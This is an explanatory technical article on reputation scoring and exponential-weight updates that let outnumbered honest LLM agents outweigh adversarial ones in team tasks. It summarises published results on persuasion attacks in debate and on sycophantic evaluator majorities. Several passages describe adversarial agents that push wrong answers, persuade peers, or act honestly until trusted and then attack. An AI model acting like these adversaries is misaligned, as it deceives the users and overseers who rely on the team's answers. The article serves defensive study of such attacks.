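# Reputation scores in repeated team tasks when most agents are adversarial

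## What does a reputation score do in a team, and when do adversaries dominate?

A reputation score is a number that a system keeps for each member of a group, updates based on the member's behavior, and uses to decide how much weight to give that member in future. Online marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks have used such scores for decades. They have recently spread to AI agents, programs in which a large language model carries out tasks with some independence. ERC-8004, a technical standard from 2025, provides a registry for posting and looking up feedback on agents, and Amazon's AWS Marketplace lets customers rate the agent products sold there. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists several other examples.

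A system can also use reputation scores inside a team, where several agents answer the same question and the system combines their answers into one. An agent is honest if it tries to answer correctly, even if it makes mistakes, and adversarial if it tries to make the team's answer wrong. An agent may be adversarial because an attacker has taken it over or because someone built it that way. The hard case is a team in which adversarial agents outnumber honest ones.

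### One round

A round starts when the system sends every agent a task, such as a mathematics problem. Each agent writes an answer, often with a short justification. In many systems the agents then exchange messages, which is called multi-agent debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a common form in which every agent receives the question again, along with the others' latest answers, and writes a new answer. This step can be repeated several times. In other systems the agents do not communicate.

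Next the system combines the answers. For a multiple-choice question, it can add up the scores of the agents behind each option and take the option with the largest total. If all the scores are the same, this is an equal vote. Free-form answers rarely match word for word, so they need a different method. In *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025) either turn each answer into a vector and pick the answer closest to the weighted average, or give all the answers and scores to another language model, which writes the final version.

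Then a judge, which may be a person or another language model, grades the result with or without a reference answer. Some systems grade each agent's own answer. Others grade only the team's answer, so they also have to work out how much each agent contributed to it (its contribution score). Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that a large contribution can be a bad one, as when an agent talks its teammates into a wrong answer.

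Finally, the system multiplies each score up or down according to the grade, and the new scores serve as the weights in the next round. The agents need not learn or remember anything between tasks, because the scores reflect their past grades. Zhang and colleagues assume that each agent keeps the same identity from round to round. An agent that could return under a new name would leave its record behind.

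### Why an equal vote fails

This example uses an invented team of five agents, so the figures derived from it below are calculated, not measured. Two agents are honest, and each is right in 75% of rounds. The other three are adversarial and always give the same wrong answer. All five start with equal scores. Ebrahimi and colleagues used the same split of honest and adversarial agents in their main experiments.

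With an equal vote, this team is never right, because the wrong answer gets three votes in every round and the right answer gets at most two. Making the honest agents more accurate would not help, since they would lose three to two even if they were right every time.

The usual argument for voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter chooses between two options, is right with the same probability above one half, and errs independently of the others, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If that probability is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Three agents that always give the same wrong answer violate both conditions, because their accuracy is zero and their errors are identical.

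An equal vote becomes hopeless when half the team is adversarial, but its accuracy suffers before that point. Suppose one adversary in the original team is replaced with an honest agent, so that three honest agents face two adversaries. If the honest agents err independently and never give the adversaries' answer by accident, and a coin settles ties, the team is right in about 63% of rounds, which is worse than asking any one of the honest agents alone. Coordination also matters, because two matching right answers would have beaten the original team's three adversaries if each had given a different wrong answer. A correct minority can also lose in a team with no adversaries. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes debates in which most of the well-meaning agents share the same error and outvote the few that have the right answer.

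A record of past rounds holds information that an equal vote ignores. In the example, an honest agent is wrong in one round out of four and an adversarial agent is wrong in all of them. After 20 rounds the honest agent has been right about 15 times and the adversarial agent never. The chance that an honest agent is wrong ten times running is roughly one in a million. Anyone with the answer key could therefore tell the two groups apart quite soon, however many adversaries there were, because each agent's record can be checked separately. This is why weighting by past performance might work where voting cannot. Ebrahimi and colleagues review earlier systems that favour historically accurate agents and credit these systems with higher accuracy and some robustness to malicious peers. They also warn that adversaries that obtain high weights can still control the answer.

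### Head count, weight and persuasion

Adversaries can dominate a team in more than one sense, and the senses come apart.

By head count, the simplest measure, a team has an adversary majority when more than half of its agents are adversarial. Honest agents can be in the minority without this being true, because some agents may be neither honest nor adversarial. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, simulated 100 agents voting on which contributions to admit to a shared knowledge base. In the harsher of two scenarios, only 25 were honest, but 20 were malicious and 10 built up trust in order to exploit it later. Even counting the 15 that gamed the rules when it suited them, the adversarial total was 45. The other 30 included agents that approved everything, agents that malfunctioned and agents that copied whoever had the highest reputation.

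A group's weight share is the sum of its scores divided by the sum of all scores. The three adversaries in the example start with 60% of the weight. For the honest pair to hold more than half, each honest score has to be more than one and a half times each adversarial score. Reputation scores can also let a minority win a vote that it would lose if all votes counted equally. Zhang and colleagues give the example of ten agents that have to find the centre of a circle from its equation. Seven answer correctly, (3, −1), while three malicious agents with high reputations answer (3, 1). An equal vote would give the correct answer, but the weighted vote goes to the three if their combined weight exceeds that of the seven, which requires their scores to be on average more than 2.3 times as high.

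Adversaries can also persuade other agents before the system combines their answers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read the opinions of five peers and then decide. Between zero and five of the peers had instructions to argue for one particular wrong option. On one set of questions about gender, where the right answer was that the text does not settle the matter, GPT-4o as the deciding agent scored 96% with two adversaries among the peers, 83% with three, 38% with four and 17% with five. On similar questions about race, o4-mini, a model built for longer reasoning, fell from 99% to 67% when the number of adversaries rose from two to three. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact percentages may not carry over to newer ones.

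The deciding agent's accuracy did not collapse completely when three of the five peers were adversaries, so it was not just counting votes. Adversaries could also persuade it without a majority. When the only adversary among the five peers lengthened its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on questions whose text contained the answer. In one transcript, a smaller model sided with a lone adversary that ran on a larger model, against four peers who had the right answer. Ko and colleagues kept no scores from question to question, so their experiment doesn't show how much a bad record would have weakened the adversaries' arguments.

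Ni (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the internal activations of agents that had yielded to a unanimous majority and found that the agents still represented the premise behind their original answer. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer, and on 89% when Ni hid that answer. Agreement at the end of a debate can therefore look stronger than it is. It is also hard for the agents themselves to undo. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that majority pressure suppresses agents' own corrections, and that reversals of a wrong consensus were infrequent but improved final accuracy the most.

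Persuasion limits what any weighting can achieve. If both honest agents in the example are persuaded by the other three, the right answer is no longer among those the system combines, so no choice of weights can recover it. Persuasion also distorts the scores, because a judge that grades final answers will mark down an honest agent for a mistake it adopted from an adversarial one.

### Separation and concentration

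Authors often write that reputation scores "converge", but they don't all mean the same thing. Johnson defines "reputation separation" to mean that, from some round onward, every honest agent's score is higher than every malicious agent's. Concentration is a stronger claim about the group, that honest agents come to hold nearly all of the weight.

In the example, let *r* be the score of an honest agent divided by the score of an adversarial one, and suppose both honest agents have the same score. Their share of the weight is then 2*r* / (2*r* + 3). With the same assumptions about honest errors and ties as before, the team performs as follows.

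| Honest score ÷ adversarial score | Honest weight share | Rounds in which the team is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 44% | 0% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% |
| 4 | 73% | 75% |
| 20 | 93% | 75% |

At a ratio of 1.2, the scores have separated but the team is still wrong every time. Past 1.5, the honest agents win whenever both are right, which happens in 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of rounds. Past 3, a single honest agent outweighs all three adversaries combined, so the team can also be right when only one honest agent is. Weighting cannot raise the team's accuracy above 75%, the accuracy of one honest agent, because the two are equally good and the team can only guess between them when they disagree.

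Some systems do not specifically aim for separation or concentration. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) sets each score by a moving average of the agent's task results, so that the score "gradually converges toward its average task performance". Suppose the three adversaries deliberately answered correctly half of the time. Their scores would settle around 0.5 each, and the two honest scores around 0.75. The scores would be clearly separated, but each group would hold 1.5 points in total, so the weight would stay evenly split however long the team went on. With repeated multiplication, however, the ratio between two scores can keep growing for as long as one agent keeps doing better than the other.

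### What decides the outcome

Whether the ratio grows in favour of the honest agents depends first on the source of the feedback. A reference answer or a test is an outside check, meaning evidence that the agents being graded did not produce. If the system instead rewards agents for agreeing with the team's own weighted answer, the three adversaries earn good grades from the first round, because they start with 60% of the weight.

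The learning rate is the constant that sets how far one round can move a score. In the example, the team gives a wrong answer in every round until the ratio passes 1.5, so a low rate means many wrong answers. A high rate reduces that number, but it also makes an agent's score drop further after each mistake, and each honest agent makes a mistake in a quarter of all rounds.

And the adversaries may adapt. The three in the example never change their behaviour, which makes them about the easiest opponents a scoring rule could face. Zhang and colleagues also consider agents that answer honestly until their scores are high and then begin to attack. Before the attack, such an agent's record can be as good as an honest agent's, and even a perfect judge would find no wrong answers to penalize.

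## How does a multiplicative update move the scores?

Multiplicative updates differ in how they set the factor that multiplies each agent's score. In the oldest rules, the factor depends on the agent's own error. In the rule that Ebrahimi and colleagues designed for teams of language models, the factor depends on the whole team's result and the agent's share in producing it.

### Exponential weights

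These rules come from the problem of prediction with expert advice. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1991) considered a learner that must make a sequence of predictions and can consult a pool of prediction algorithms. The learner has reason to believe that one of them is good but doesn't know which. In *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012) give the example of someone who guesses each morning whether a stock will rise or fall, after hearing several experts' predictions. The weighted majority algorithm starts every expert at a weight of 1 and predicts the outcome whose supporters have more total weight. If an expert was wrong, the algorithm then multiplies that expert's weight by 1 − η, where η (eta) is the learning rate.

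Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended this to errors of different sizes. Each agent receives a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, for example 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and 0.5 for one that is half right. The update is called Hedge, or exponential weights:

new score = old score × exp(−η × loss)

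An agent's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so the scores don't need to sum to a fixed value. They can also start out unequal if there is reason to trust certain agents more.

Taking logarithms shows what the rule keeps track of:

ln(score after *T* rounds) = ln(starting score) − η × (sum of the agent's losses in those rounds)

The logarithm of an agent's score falls in proportion to its total loss, so the order of its losses and the losses of other agents don't affect it. If two agents start with equal scores, the ratio of their scores is exp(η × the difference between their total losses). Weight shares depend only on these ratios, so when all five agents in a team fail a task, every score shrinks by the same factor and the shares don't change. For the same reason, an agent that errs in 90% of rounds pulls away from one that errs in 95% as fast, on average, as a perfect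 agent pulls away from one that errs in 5%.

Freund and Schapire make no assumption about where the losses come from, and an adversary may even choose them after seeing the current weights. The update does not use the number of adversarial agents. It requires a separate loss for each agent, so somebody has to grade five answers per round instead of one.

### Three rounds at a learning rate of 0.1

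The invented team from before has two honest agents, A and B, that are each right in 75% of rounds, and three adversaries that always give the same wrong answer. Suppose A and B are both right in the first and third rounds, but only A is right in the second. With η = 0.1, a wrong answer multiplies a score by exp(−0.1), or about 0.905.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of each adversary | Honest weight share |
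|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40.0% |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.905 | 42.4% |
| After round 2 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.819 | 43.7% |
| After round 3 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.741 | 46.2% |

The team answers wrongly in all three rounds because the adversaries hold more than half of the weight at the start of each one. The honest pair still gains every time because the judge grades each agent's own answer, not the team's. The gain is smallest in the second round, when B has the same loss as each adversary. Over many rounds, an honest agent has an average loss of 0.25 and an adversary a loss of 1, so the logarithm of the ratio of the honest agent's score to the adversary's grows by an average of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 per round.

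Arora and colleagues mostly use a slightly different factor, 1 − η × cost, where the cost ranges from −1 to 1 and a negative cost is a gain. For a cost of 1 at η = 0.1, the factor is 0.9 instead of 0.905. They consider the two versions similar, though the guarantees they prove for them differ in detail.

### One reward for the whole team

Ebrahimi and colleagues use a factor of this linear type, but the judge grades only the team's final answer. It assigns a reward between −1 and 1, and the update for each agent's credibility score is:

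new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × team reward)

The agents' contributions sum to 1, so they divide the reward or penalty among the team. The size of a contribution represents how much the agent influenced the result, and the sign of the reward represents whether the result was good. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' conference slides, η is 0.1. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, this update is the linear rule with the agent's cost set to minus its contribution times the reward.

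Suppose the example team gives its usual wrong answer and the reward is −1. If the judge considers all five agents equally responsible, each contribution is 0.2, every score falls by 2%, and the honest share stays at 40%, even though the judge has correctly recognised the answer as wrong. If the judge assigns each adversary a contribution of one third and the honest agents zero, the adversaries' scores fall by 3.3% and the honest share rises to 40.8%. Under exponential weights, the honest share rose to 42.4% in the first round. The credibility scores move more slowly because the three adversaries split a single penalty, whereas exponential weights apply the full penalty to each.

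The team reward is the same for everybody, so all the separation between agents has to come from the contributions.

### Finding the contributions

Ebrahimi and colleagues have two methods for this. One is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Imagine that the agents' answers arrive one at a time in random order, and that the system combines the answers it has so far after each arrival. An agent's Shapley value is the average change in the reward when its answer arrives:

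φ(*i*) = sum over all *S* of [ |*S*|! × (*N* − |*S*| − 1)! / *N*! ] × [ *R*(*S* and *i*) − *R*(*S*) ]

Here *N* is the number of agents, *S* runs over every set of the other agents' answers, |*S*| is the number of answers in *S*, and *R*(*S*) is the reward for the answer the system would produce from *S* alone. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the answers in *S* arrive before agent *i*'s.

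In a small example, three agents vote with equal scores. Two are honest and right, and one is adversarial. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for a tie or no answers. The agents can arrive in six orders. In five of them, a given honest agent raises the reward by 1 by arriving first, forcing a tie or breaking one. In the sixth, it arrives just after the other honest agent and changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 5/6. The adversary lowers the reward by 1 in four orders and changes nothing in the two where it arrives last, so its value is −2/3. The three values sum to 1, the reward for the full team.

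Shapley values sum to the reward for the full team minus the reward for no answers, so they sum to 1 if the team is right and −1 if it is wrong. When a team of one honest agent and two adversaries is wrong, the honest agent's value is 2/3 and each adversary's is −5/6. The update multiplies each value by the reward, so using these values directly with a reward of −1 would raise each adversary's score by 8.3% and lower the honest agent's by 6.7%. Ebrahimi and colleagues require contributions to sum to 1, so the formula they print needs another step, such as dividing each value by the total. Each adversary's score then falls by 8.3% and the honest agent's rises by 6.7%.

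With that correction, and if an empty set of answers earns zero reward, an agent's contribution times the team reward equals its Shapley value. The rule then resembles exponential weights, in that each agent has its own gain or loss and an honest agent's score can rise even when its team fails.

The drawback of Shapley values is the number of subsets to evaluate. Five agents have 32 subsets (counting the empty one), and twenty have more than a million. If the agents talk to each other, removing one also changes what the others say, so each subset would need its own debate. Ebrahimi and colleagues use Shapley values only when agents do not communicate and no language model combines their answers.

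In other cases, a language model acts as judge. It receives the question, the final answer, the log of messages and the agents' outputs, and gives each agent a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers summing to 1. It is prompted to count an agent's influence on its peers as well as its direct input to the answer. The agents never see the numbers, as a precaution against gaming. In the sample prompts for mathematics, the judge gets a reference solution when it grades the team's answer, but the instructions for assigning contributions do not mention one.

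Such a judge cannot return a negative contribution. When the team fails, an honest agent receives at most zero, even if it argued for the right answer throughout. Ebrahimi and colleagues report that scores based on the judge's contributions closely approximate those based on Shapley values. They base this on the scores following similar paths, but only the teams with a judge communicated. Comparing both methods on the same rounds would give stronger evidence.

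### Combining the answers

When the system combines the next round's answers, it can pick the one whose vector is closest in direction to the score-weighted average of all the answers' vectors, called the weighted centroid. When there are only two distinct answers and their vectors have equal length, this amounts to a weighted vote, because the centroid points more towards the answer with the larger total score. The method is less predictable with free-form answers, because close vectors reflect similar content and wording, which doesn't guarantee that the answers are equally correct.

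Doubling or halving every score doesn't change the centroid's choice, because only the direction counts. It may change the result under the alternative method, where another language model, the coordinator, writes the team's answer. A coordinator might treat an answer with a score of 0.05 as untrustworthy even if all the other scores were just as low. It also has no fixed formula, so it could choose the adversaries' answer even when honest agents hold most of the weight. In the experiments, the coordinator ran on the same small models as the agents.

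### The expected change in a score

How a credibility score moves in the long run depends on the average change in its logarithm. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not derive this, but it follows from their update in a few lines. Let *c* be an agent's contribution in a round and *R* the team's reward. For small *x*, ln(1 + *x*) is close to *x* − *x*²/2, so the logarithm of the score changes by about

η*cR* − η²*c*²*R*²/2

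The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive if the two quantities tend to be high in the same rounds. The expected change per round is therefore about

η × [ mean(*c*) × mean(*R*) + cov(*c*, *R*) ] − (η²/2) × mean(*c*²*R*²)

The last term lowers the score slightly. With η = 0.1, a contribution of 0.2 and a reward of 1 or −1, its magnitude is 0.0002, compared with 0.02 for the leading term.

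In the first part of the bracket, the average reward determines whether all scores rise or fall, and each agent's average contribution determines how fast its score moves. Frequent contributors therefore rise fastest when the average reward is positive and fall fastest when it is negative. The covariance term favors agents that contribute more in rounds with higher rewards. Because the contributions sum to 1 in every round, the covariances of all the agents sum to zero, so the adversaries lose whatever the honest agents gain through this term.

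Suppose a team of two honest agents and three adversaries is right in 20% of rounds, for an average reward of −0.6. When the team is right, the judge credits each honest agent with 0.4 and the three adversaries with 0.2 between them. When it is wrong, each honest agent gets 0.1 and the adversaries share 0.8. An honest agent's average contribution is 0.16. The first part of the bracket is 0.16 × −0.6 = −0.096 and the covariance is +0.096, so its score stays level apart from the small drag. For an adversary the two parts are −0.136 and −0.064, so at η = 0.1 its score falls by about 2% per round. After 100 rounds an honest score would be more than seven times an adversarial one, even though the team was usually wrong and the honest scores did not rise.

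All of this depends on the judge distinguishing good influence from bad. If it credited every agent with 0.2 in every round, all the covariances would be zero and the scores would never separate.

### When the team nearly always fails

A team with an adversary majority may start out wrong in every round, as the example team does. The reward is then always −1, so its covariance with any agent's contribution is zero. Ignoring the small drag, each agent's score shrinks at a rate of η times its average contribution, regardless of anything else about the agent.

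Each failure lowers the score of every agent that contributed to it. Starting from 0.5 at η = 0.1, an agent with a contribution of 0.2 in each round falls to 0.07 after 100 failures, one with 0.1 falls to 0.18, and one that the judge credits with nothing stays at 0.5. The honest agents gain relative weight if the judge holds them less responsible for the failures than the adversaries, which is reasonable to expect from a good judge. But the rule does not distinguish between an honest agent that lost the argument and an agent that never took part in it. An honest agent that argues at length and nearly wins may even look like a larger contributor than an adversary that stays quiet and leaves the arguing to the other two. Under exponential weights, the quiet adversary would take a full loss each time its own answer was wrong.

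Once the team begins to win, contributing raises an agent's score instead of lowering it, and an idle agent falls behind because its score stays the same. Until then, low scores across the team are a sign that it keeps failing, and only the ratios between scores give information about who is to blame.

### Do the published scores follow the published rule?

Ebrahimi and colleagues print the full figures for two rounds, each with five agents and a reward of −1, and the figures do not match the equation. At η = 0.1, an agent with a contribution of 0.20 should lose 2% of its score, yet the scores of all four such agents, three in one round and one in the other, do not change. Agents with a contribution of zero should keep the same scores, but their scores rise.

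| Contribution | Change by the printed equation | Change in the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0% | about +2% |
| 0.15 | −1.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.20 | −2% | about 0% |
| 0.25 | −2.5% | −0.5% |
| 0.40 | −4% | about −2% |

Every published change is about two percentage points higher than it should be, possibly because the software first subtracts the average contribution, 1/*N*, which is 0.20 for five agents. The factor would then be 1 + η × (contribution − 1/*N*) × reward. This is an inference from ten pairs of numbers, and Ebrahimi and colleagues do not mention such a step.

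A 1/*N* term in every agent's contribution would make little difference to the agents' relative scores. To first order, an update changes the logarithm of the ratio between two scores by η × reward × the difference between the two agents' contributions. The 1/*N* term cancels in that difference, so it changes only the common level of the scores.

Rescaling the scores so that their squares sum to 1 fits the published values even better than subtracting the average. In both rounds, the squares of the five published scores sum to almost exactly 1 before and after the update. For example, the squares of 0.4841, 0.3613, 0.4034, 0.4561 and 0.5139 sum to 0.9997. Applying the printed equation and then rescaling matches all ten published values to within about 0.0001, while subtracting the average misses some of them by 0.0002. If the software does this, the ratios between scores follow the printed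 equation exactly, and the rescaling only resets their overall level after each round.

Rescaling would also resolve two other problems. First, Ebrahimi and colleagues state that credibility scores lie between 0 and 1, but the printed rule has no cap. Five agents that started at 0.5, succeeded in every round and shared the credit equally would all pass 1 in round 36. Scores whose squares sum to 1 can never exceed 1. Rescaling also preserves the ratios between scores, whereas a cap would hold back the leaders while the others caught up. Second, the starting value is unclear, because the paper suggests a default such as 0.5 while the slides give 1/*N*, or 0.2 for a team of five. Rescaling would turn either value into 0.447. In a team of two, equal starting scores would become 0.707. One of the paper's two-agent plots is consistent with this, since its vertical axis runs from about 0.55 to 0.85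 and so excludes a start at 0.5.

The same two rounds show how much an agent's contribution can differ from its own accuracy. In one, the team answered C when the right answer was D, although two agents had ended on D. The judge gave one of these two a contribution of 0.25, the highest in the team, so its score fell the most. The other got 0.20, and its score did not change. The agent with 0.25 had answered C for part of the discussion, and the judge may have blamed it for helping to spread the error. Exponential weights based on the agents' final answers would have left both scores unchanged and cut the other three by almost 10%.

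## When do outnumbered honest agents end up with most of the weight?

Suppose a judge correctly grades every agent's own answer in every round. Under exponential weights, honest agents then gain most of the weight if they err less often than the adversaries. The number of adversaries affects only how long this takes, and the effect is small.

### The crossover time

Take a team of *h* honest agents and *m* adversarial ones, all starting with a score of 1. The loss gap, written γ (gamma), is the average loss per round of an adversary minus that of an honest agent. After *t* rounds an adversary's total loss exceeds an honest agent's by γ*t*, so its score is smaller by a factor of exp(−ηγ*t*). If the members of each group have equal losses, this gives

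adversarial weight ÷ honest weight = (*m*/*h*) × exp(−ηγ*t*)

The two groups hold equal weight when this ratio is 1. Taking logarithms gives the crossover time:

*t* = ln(*m*/*h*) / (ηγ)

In the hypothetical team of two honest agents and three adversaries, the honest agents have an average loss of 0.25 and the adversaries have an average loss of 1, so γ is 0.75. With η = 0.1, the crossover time is ln(1.5) / 0.075 = 5.4, so the honest pair has most of the weight after 6 rounds. With the same losses and η, one honest agent needs 19 rounds against four adversaries and 62 rounds against 99 adversaries.

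Each round shrinks the adversaries' relative weight by the same proportion, about 7% here, so the number of rounds honest agents need to gain most of the weight grows only logarithmically with the number of adversaries. Ten times as many adversaries adds about 31 rounds, whether the number rises from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The loss gap matters much more. If adversaries answer correctly often enough to cut the gap from 0.75 to 0.15, the honest agents need five times as many rounds.

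The formula treats the honest agents' errors as evenly spread over the rounds. If the two honest agents err at random and independently, they hold more than half of the weight in 24% of teams after five rounds, 66% after six, and 98% after eight.

The outcome also depends on whether the members of each group have equal losses. Suppose that two of the three adversaries are always wrong, but the third is right 80% of the time and saves its wrong answers for the questions it cares about. The adversaries' average loss is still far above the honest agents' 0.25. At η = 0.1, the honest pair outweighs the adversaries after about 10 rounds, as the two that are always wrong lose weight. But the third adversary errs less often than either honest agent, and after about 139 rounds it outweighs both of them together.

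In the long run, honest agents end up with most of the weight if the best of them has a lower average loss than the best adversary. One good honest agent is therefore enough, even if the others are poor, unless an adversary is at least as accurate. The rule selects for low loss, so it selects for honesty only if the adversaries' attacks raise their own losses.

### How much the team loses on the way

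A regret bound limits how much the team's total loss can exceed that of its best members. The team's loss in a round is the average of the agents' losses, weighted by their shares of the total weight. This is the expected loss of a team that follows one agent at random, choosing each with probability equal to its share.

Suppose that *h* of the *N* agents are equally good and each has a total loss of *L* after *T* rounds. The scores sum to *N* at the start. At the end they sum to at least *h* × exp(−η*L*), because the good agents alone hold that much. In each round, the sum of the scores shrinks to at most exp(−η × team's loss + η²/8) times its previous value, by a standard inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma. Multiplying these factors over *T* rounds, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

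team's total loss − *L* ≤ ln(*N*/*h*)/η + η*T*/8

For the example team over 100 rounds at η = 0.1, the right-hand side is 9.2 + 1.25, or about 10.4. If two honest agents make 25 errors each, the team's expected total is at most 35.4 errors. With one honest agent among 100, the right-hand side rises to 47.3.

The first term is close to the team's actual extra loss. If the loss gap is steady, the extra loss summed over all rounds is about 9.4 for the example team. The size of the gap hardly affects this total, because a smaller gap lets the adversaries keep their influence longer but adds less loss in each round.

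The bound is tighter when several agents are good, because it uses ln(*N*/*h*) where bounds that compare the team with its single best member use ln *N*. *A parameter-free hedging algorithm* (2009) contains an early result of this kind, for a rule that needs no learning rate. If a fraction ε of the experts are good, the rule's extra loss after *t* rounds is at most about √(3*t*(1 + ln(1/ε))) when *t* is large. In *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts* (2014), one bound on the extra loss over *T* rounds is √*T* × (ln(1/ε)/*c* + *c*), where *c* is a constant. Neither leading term contains the total number of experts.

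Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026) prove a version for exponential weights with different constants in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*. One term of their bound has the same ln(1/ε)/η form, but the other grows with the variation in the agents' losses rather than the number of rounds. Rounds in which every agent has the same loss leave the weight shares unchanged and add nothing to this second term.

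A team that takes a weighted vote can do somewhat worse than one that follows a random agent. When the vote is wrong, at least half of the weight was on wrong answers, so the number of wrong team votes is at most twice the team's loss as defined above. The example team stays well below this limit. Over 100 rounds, its vote would give about six more wrong answers than one honest agent working alone.

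Those extra errors come mostly at the beginning. With one honest agent against 99 constant liars, the first 62 answers are all wrong. A regret bound adds up losses regardless of what each task was for, so it helps little if one of those 62 answers leads to an irreversible action. A system could avoid this by grading the agents on practice tasks before using their answers, provided that the adversaries behave the same way on practice tasks as on real ones.

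The bound is also relative to the best agent. Exponential weights can find a good agent in a bad team, but they can't produce good answers if no agent gives them. If every agent is wrong 90% of the time, the bound guarantees only that the team will be wrong not much more than 90% of the time.

### A proof for sycophantic majorities

*Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) applies the same mathematics to evaluators. A learning agent, such as a simulated robot, adjusts its behavior to earn more reward from a panel of evaluators, most of whom reward the wrong behavior. Some may be sycophantic and reward whatever the learner is already inclined to do. The system keeps a score for each evaluator and trains the learner on the score-weighted average of their rewards.

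Their Proposition 2, "exponential trust concentration", states that the biased evaluators' share of the weight after *t* updates is at most

(number of biased evaluators ÷ number of truthful ones) × exp(−ηγ*t*)

This holds under a condition that Ghasemi and Crowley call informational dominance, which requires every biased evaluator's expected loss to exceed every truthful evaluator's by at least γ. Because the condition applies to each evaluator and not just to group averages, it rules out the accurate adversary that overtook the honest pair above. It is stricter than the long-run result requires, because a single inaccurate truthful evaluator can violate it even when another truthful evaluator has a lower expected loss than all the biased ones.

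The proof replaces the evaluators' changing losses with averages, so the formula is best read as the expected path of the weights. An unlucky run of losses can push the biased evaluators' share of the weight above that path for a while.

The losses come from occasional checks against what Ghasemi and Crowley call axioms, such as safety constraints, physical constants or logical facts. At each check, an evaluator's loss is the absolute difference between the reward it reported and the value of the check. Because the check is external, the majority can't make a false report look accurate by agreeing on it.

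In the main experiments, the system makes a check in about one of every ten steps. The *t* in the formula is the number of checks, so the crossover takes about ten times as many steps as it would with a check at every step.

The first experiment uses a 10 × 10 grid in which a learner should reach a goal worth 20 points and avoid lava, which deducts 50. Another square, labelled candy, is worth nothing. Four fifths of the evaluators report 10 points for the candy and a loss of only 1 point for the lava. A learner trained on the average reward heads for the candy. So does one trained on the median, because the median equals any value that more than half of the evaluators report.

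The biased evaluators lose almost all their weight because safety checks expose their false reports about lava. A check on lava gives −50 where they report −1, so each has a loss of 49. At the learning rate of 0.5 that Ghasemi and Crowley selected, one such check multiplies a biased evaluator's score by exp(−24.5), or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Their false reports about candy then lose influence too, without any check having to reveal them. Evaluators that lied only about candy would have been much harder to catch with this safety check.

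The second experiment trains a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to move forward. Eight of ten evaluators penalize speed, so a learner that averages their rewards ends up standing still. With reputation scores, the learner reaches a speed above 2, and Ghasemi and Crowley report that it performs about as well as one trained on the true reward. While the robot stands still, the true reward is about 1 and the biased evaluators report 0, so the loss gap is about 1 if the truthful evaluators make no errors. With that gap and η = 0.05, the crossover formula implies that the eight biased evaluators would lose their majority of the weight after 28 checks, or about 280 steps, which is very early in the 50,000-step run.

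That success depends on a strong check. Ghasemi and Crowley describe it in one place as a test of whether the robot makes progress when it exerts effort, but their table of settings lists the signal as the true reward. If the table is right, the system received the true reward in a tenth of the steps. The experiment would then show that a small sample of true rewards can expose a large biased majority, but it would be weaker evidence that a rough safety rule can do the same.

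In the third experiment, a learner chooses repeatedly among ten options, and ten evaluators report on the results. When 80% of evaluators are biased, the loss relative to the best option grows more and more slowly for a learner using reputation scores, but at a constant rate for one using the plain average of the reports. A learner that imitates the majority earns a reward of about 0.94, compared with 2.13 for the learner using reputation scores. A method that infers reliability from agreement works best when 20% of evaluators are biased, but its performance has collapsed by the time 60% are.

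All the methods fail when every evaluator is biased. Ghasemi and Crowley write that their system then recognizes every source as untrustworthy and reduces all the scores to zero. But their algorithm rescales the scores to sum to 1 after each check, so they can't all approach zero. If ten biased evaluators lose equally at every check, each keeps a share of one tenth. Rejecting the whole panel requires an absolute test, such as a limit on the losses themselves, because relative weights only compare the evaluators with each other.

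### Scores that average past accuracy

Many reputation systems estimate how often an agent does well and use the estimate as its score. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed a system of this kind for electronic commerce. If an agent has received *r* units of positive feedback and *s* of negative feedback, the expected probability of a good result next time is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

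The formula comes from the beta distribution, which describes how plausible each success rate is after a given number of successes and failures. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and an agent with seven good results and one bad one has a score of 0.8. Jøsang and Ismail convert this score to a rating between −1 and 1 to show users, since people find a single number easier to read than a distribution. They also include a forgetting factor, which multiplies older feedback by a number below 1 at each step so that the rating follows changes in behavior.

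An estimate like this can help a buyer choose a seller, but as a voting weight it has the same weakness as a moving average of task results, because the scores settle near the agents' accuracies and stop moving apart. If the three adversaries are right 60% of the time and the two honest agents 75%, the adversaries' scores total 1.8 and the honest agents' total 1.5. The honest share of the weight then stays at about 45%, even if old results are forgotten.

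Averages give honest agents most of the weight only when the ratio of honest to adversarial accuracy exceeds *m*/*h*, the number of adversaries per honest agent. If one honest agent is never wrong and faces 99 adversaries, the adversaries would have to be right less than about 1% of the time for it to get most of the weight.

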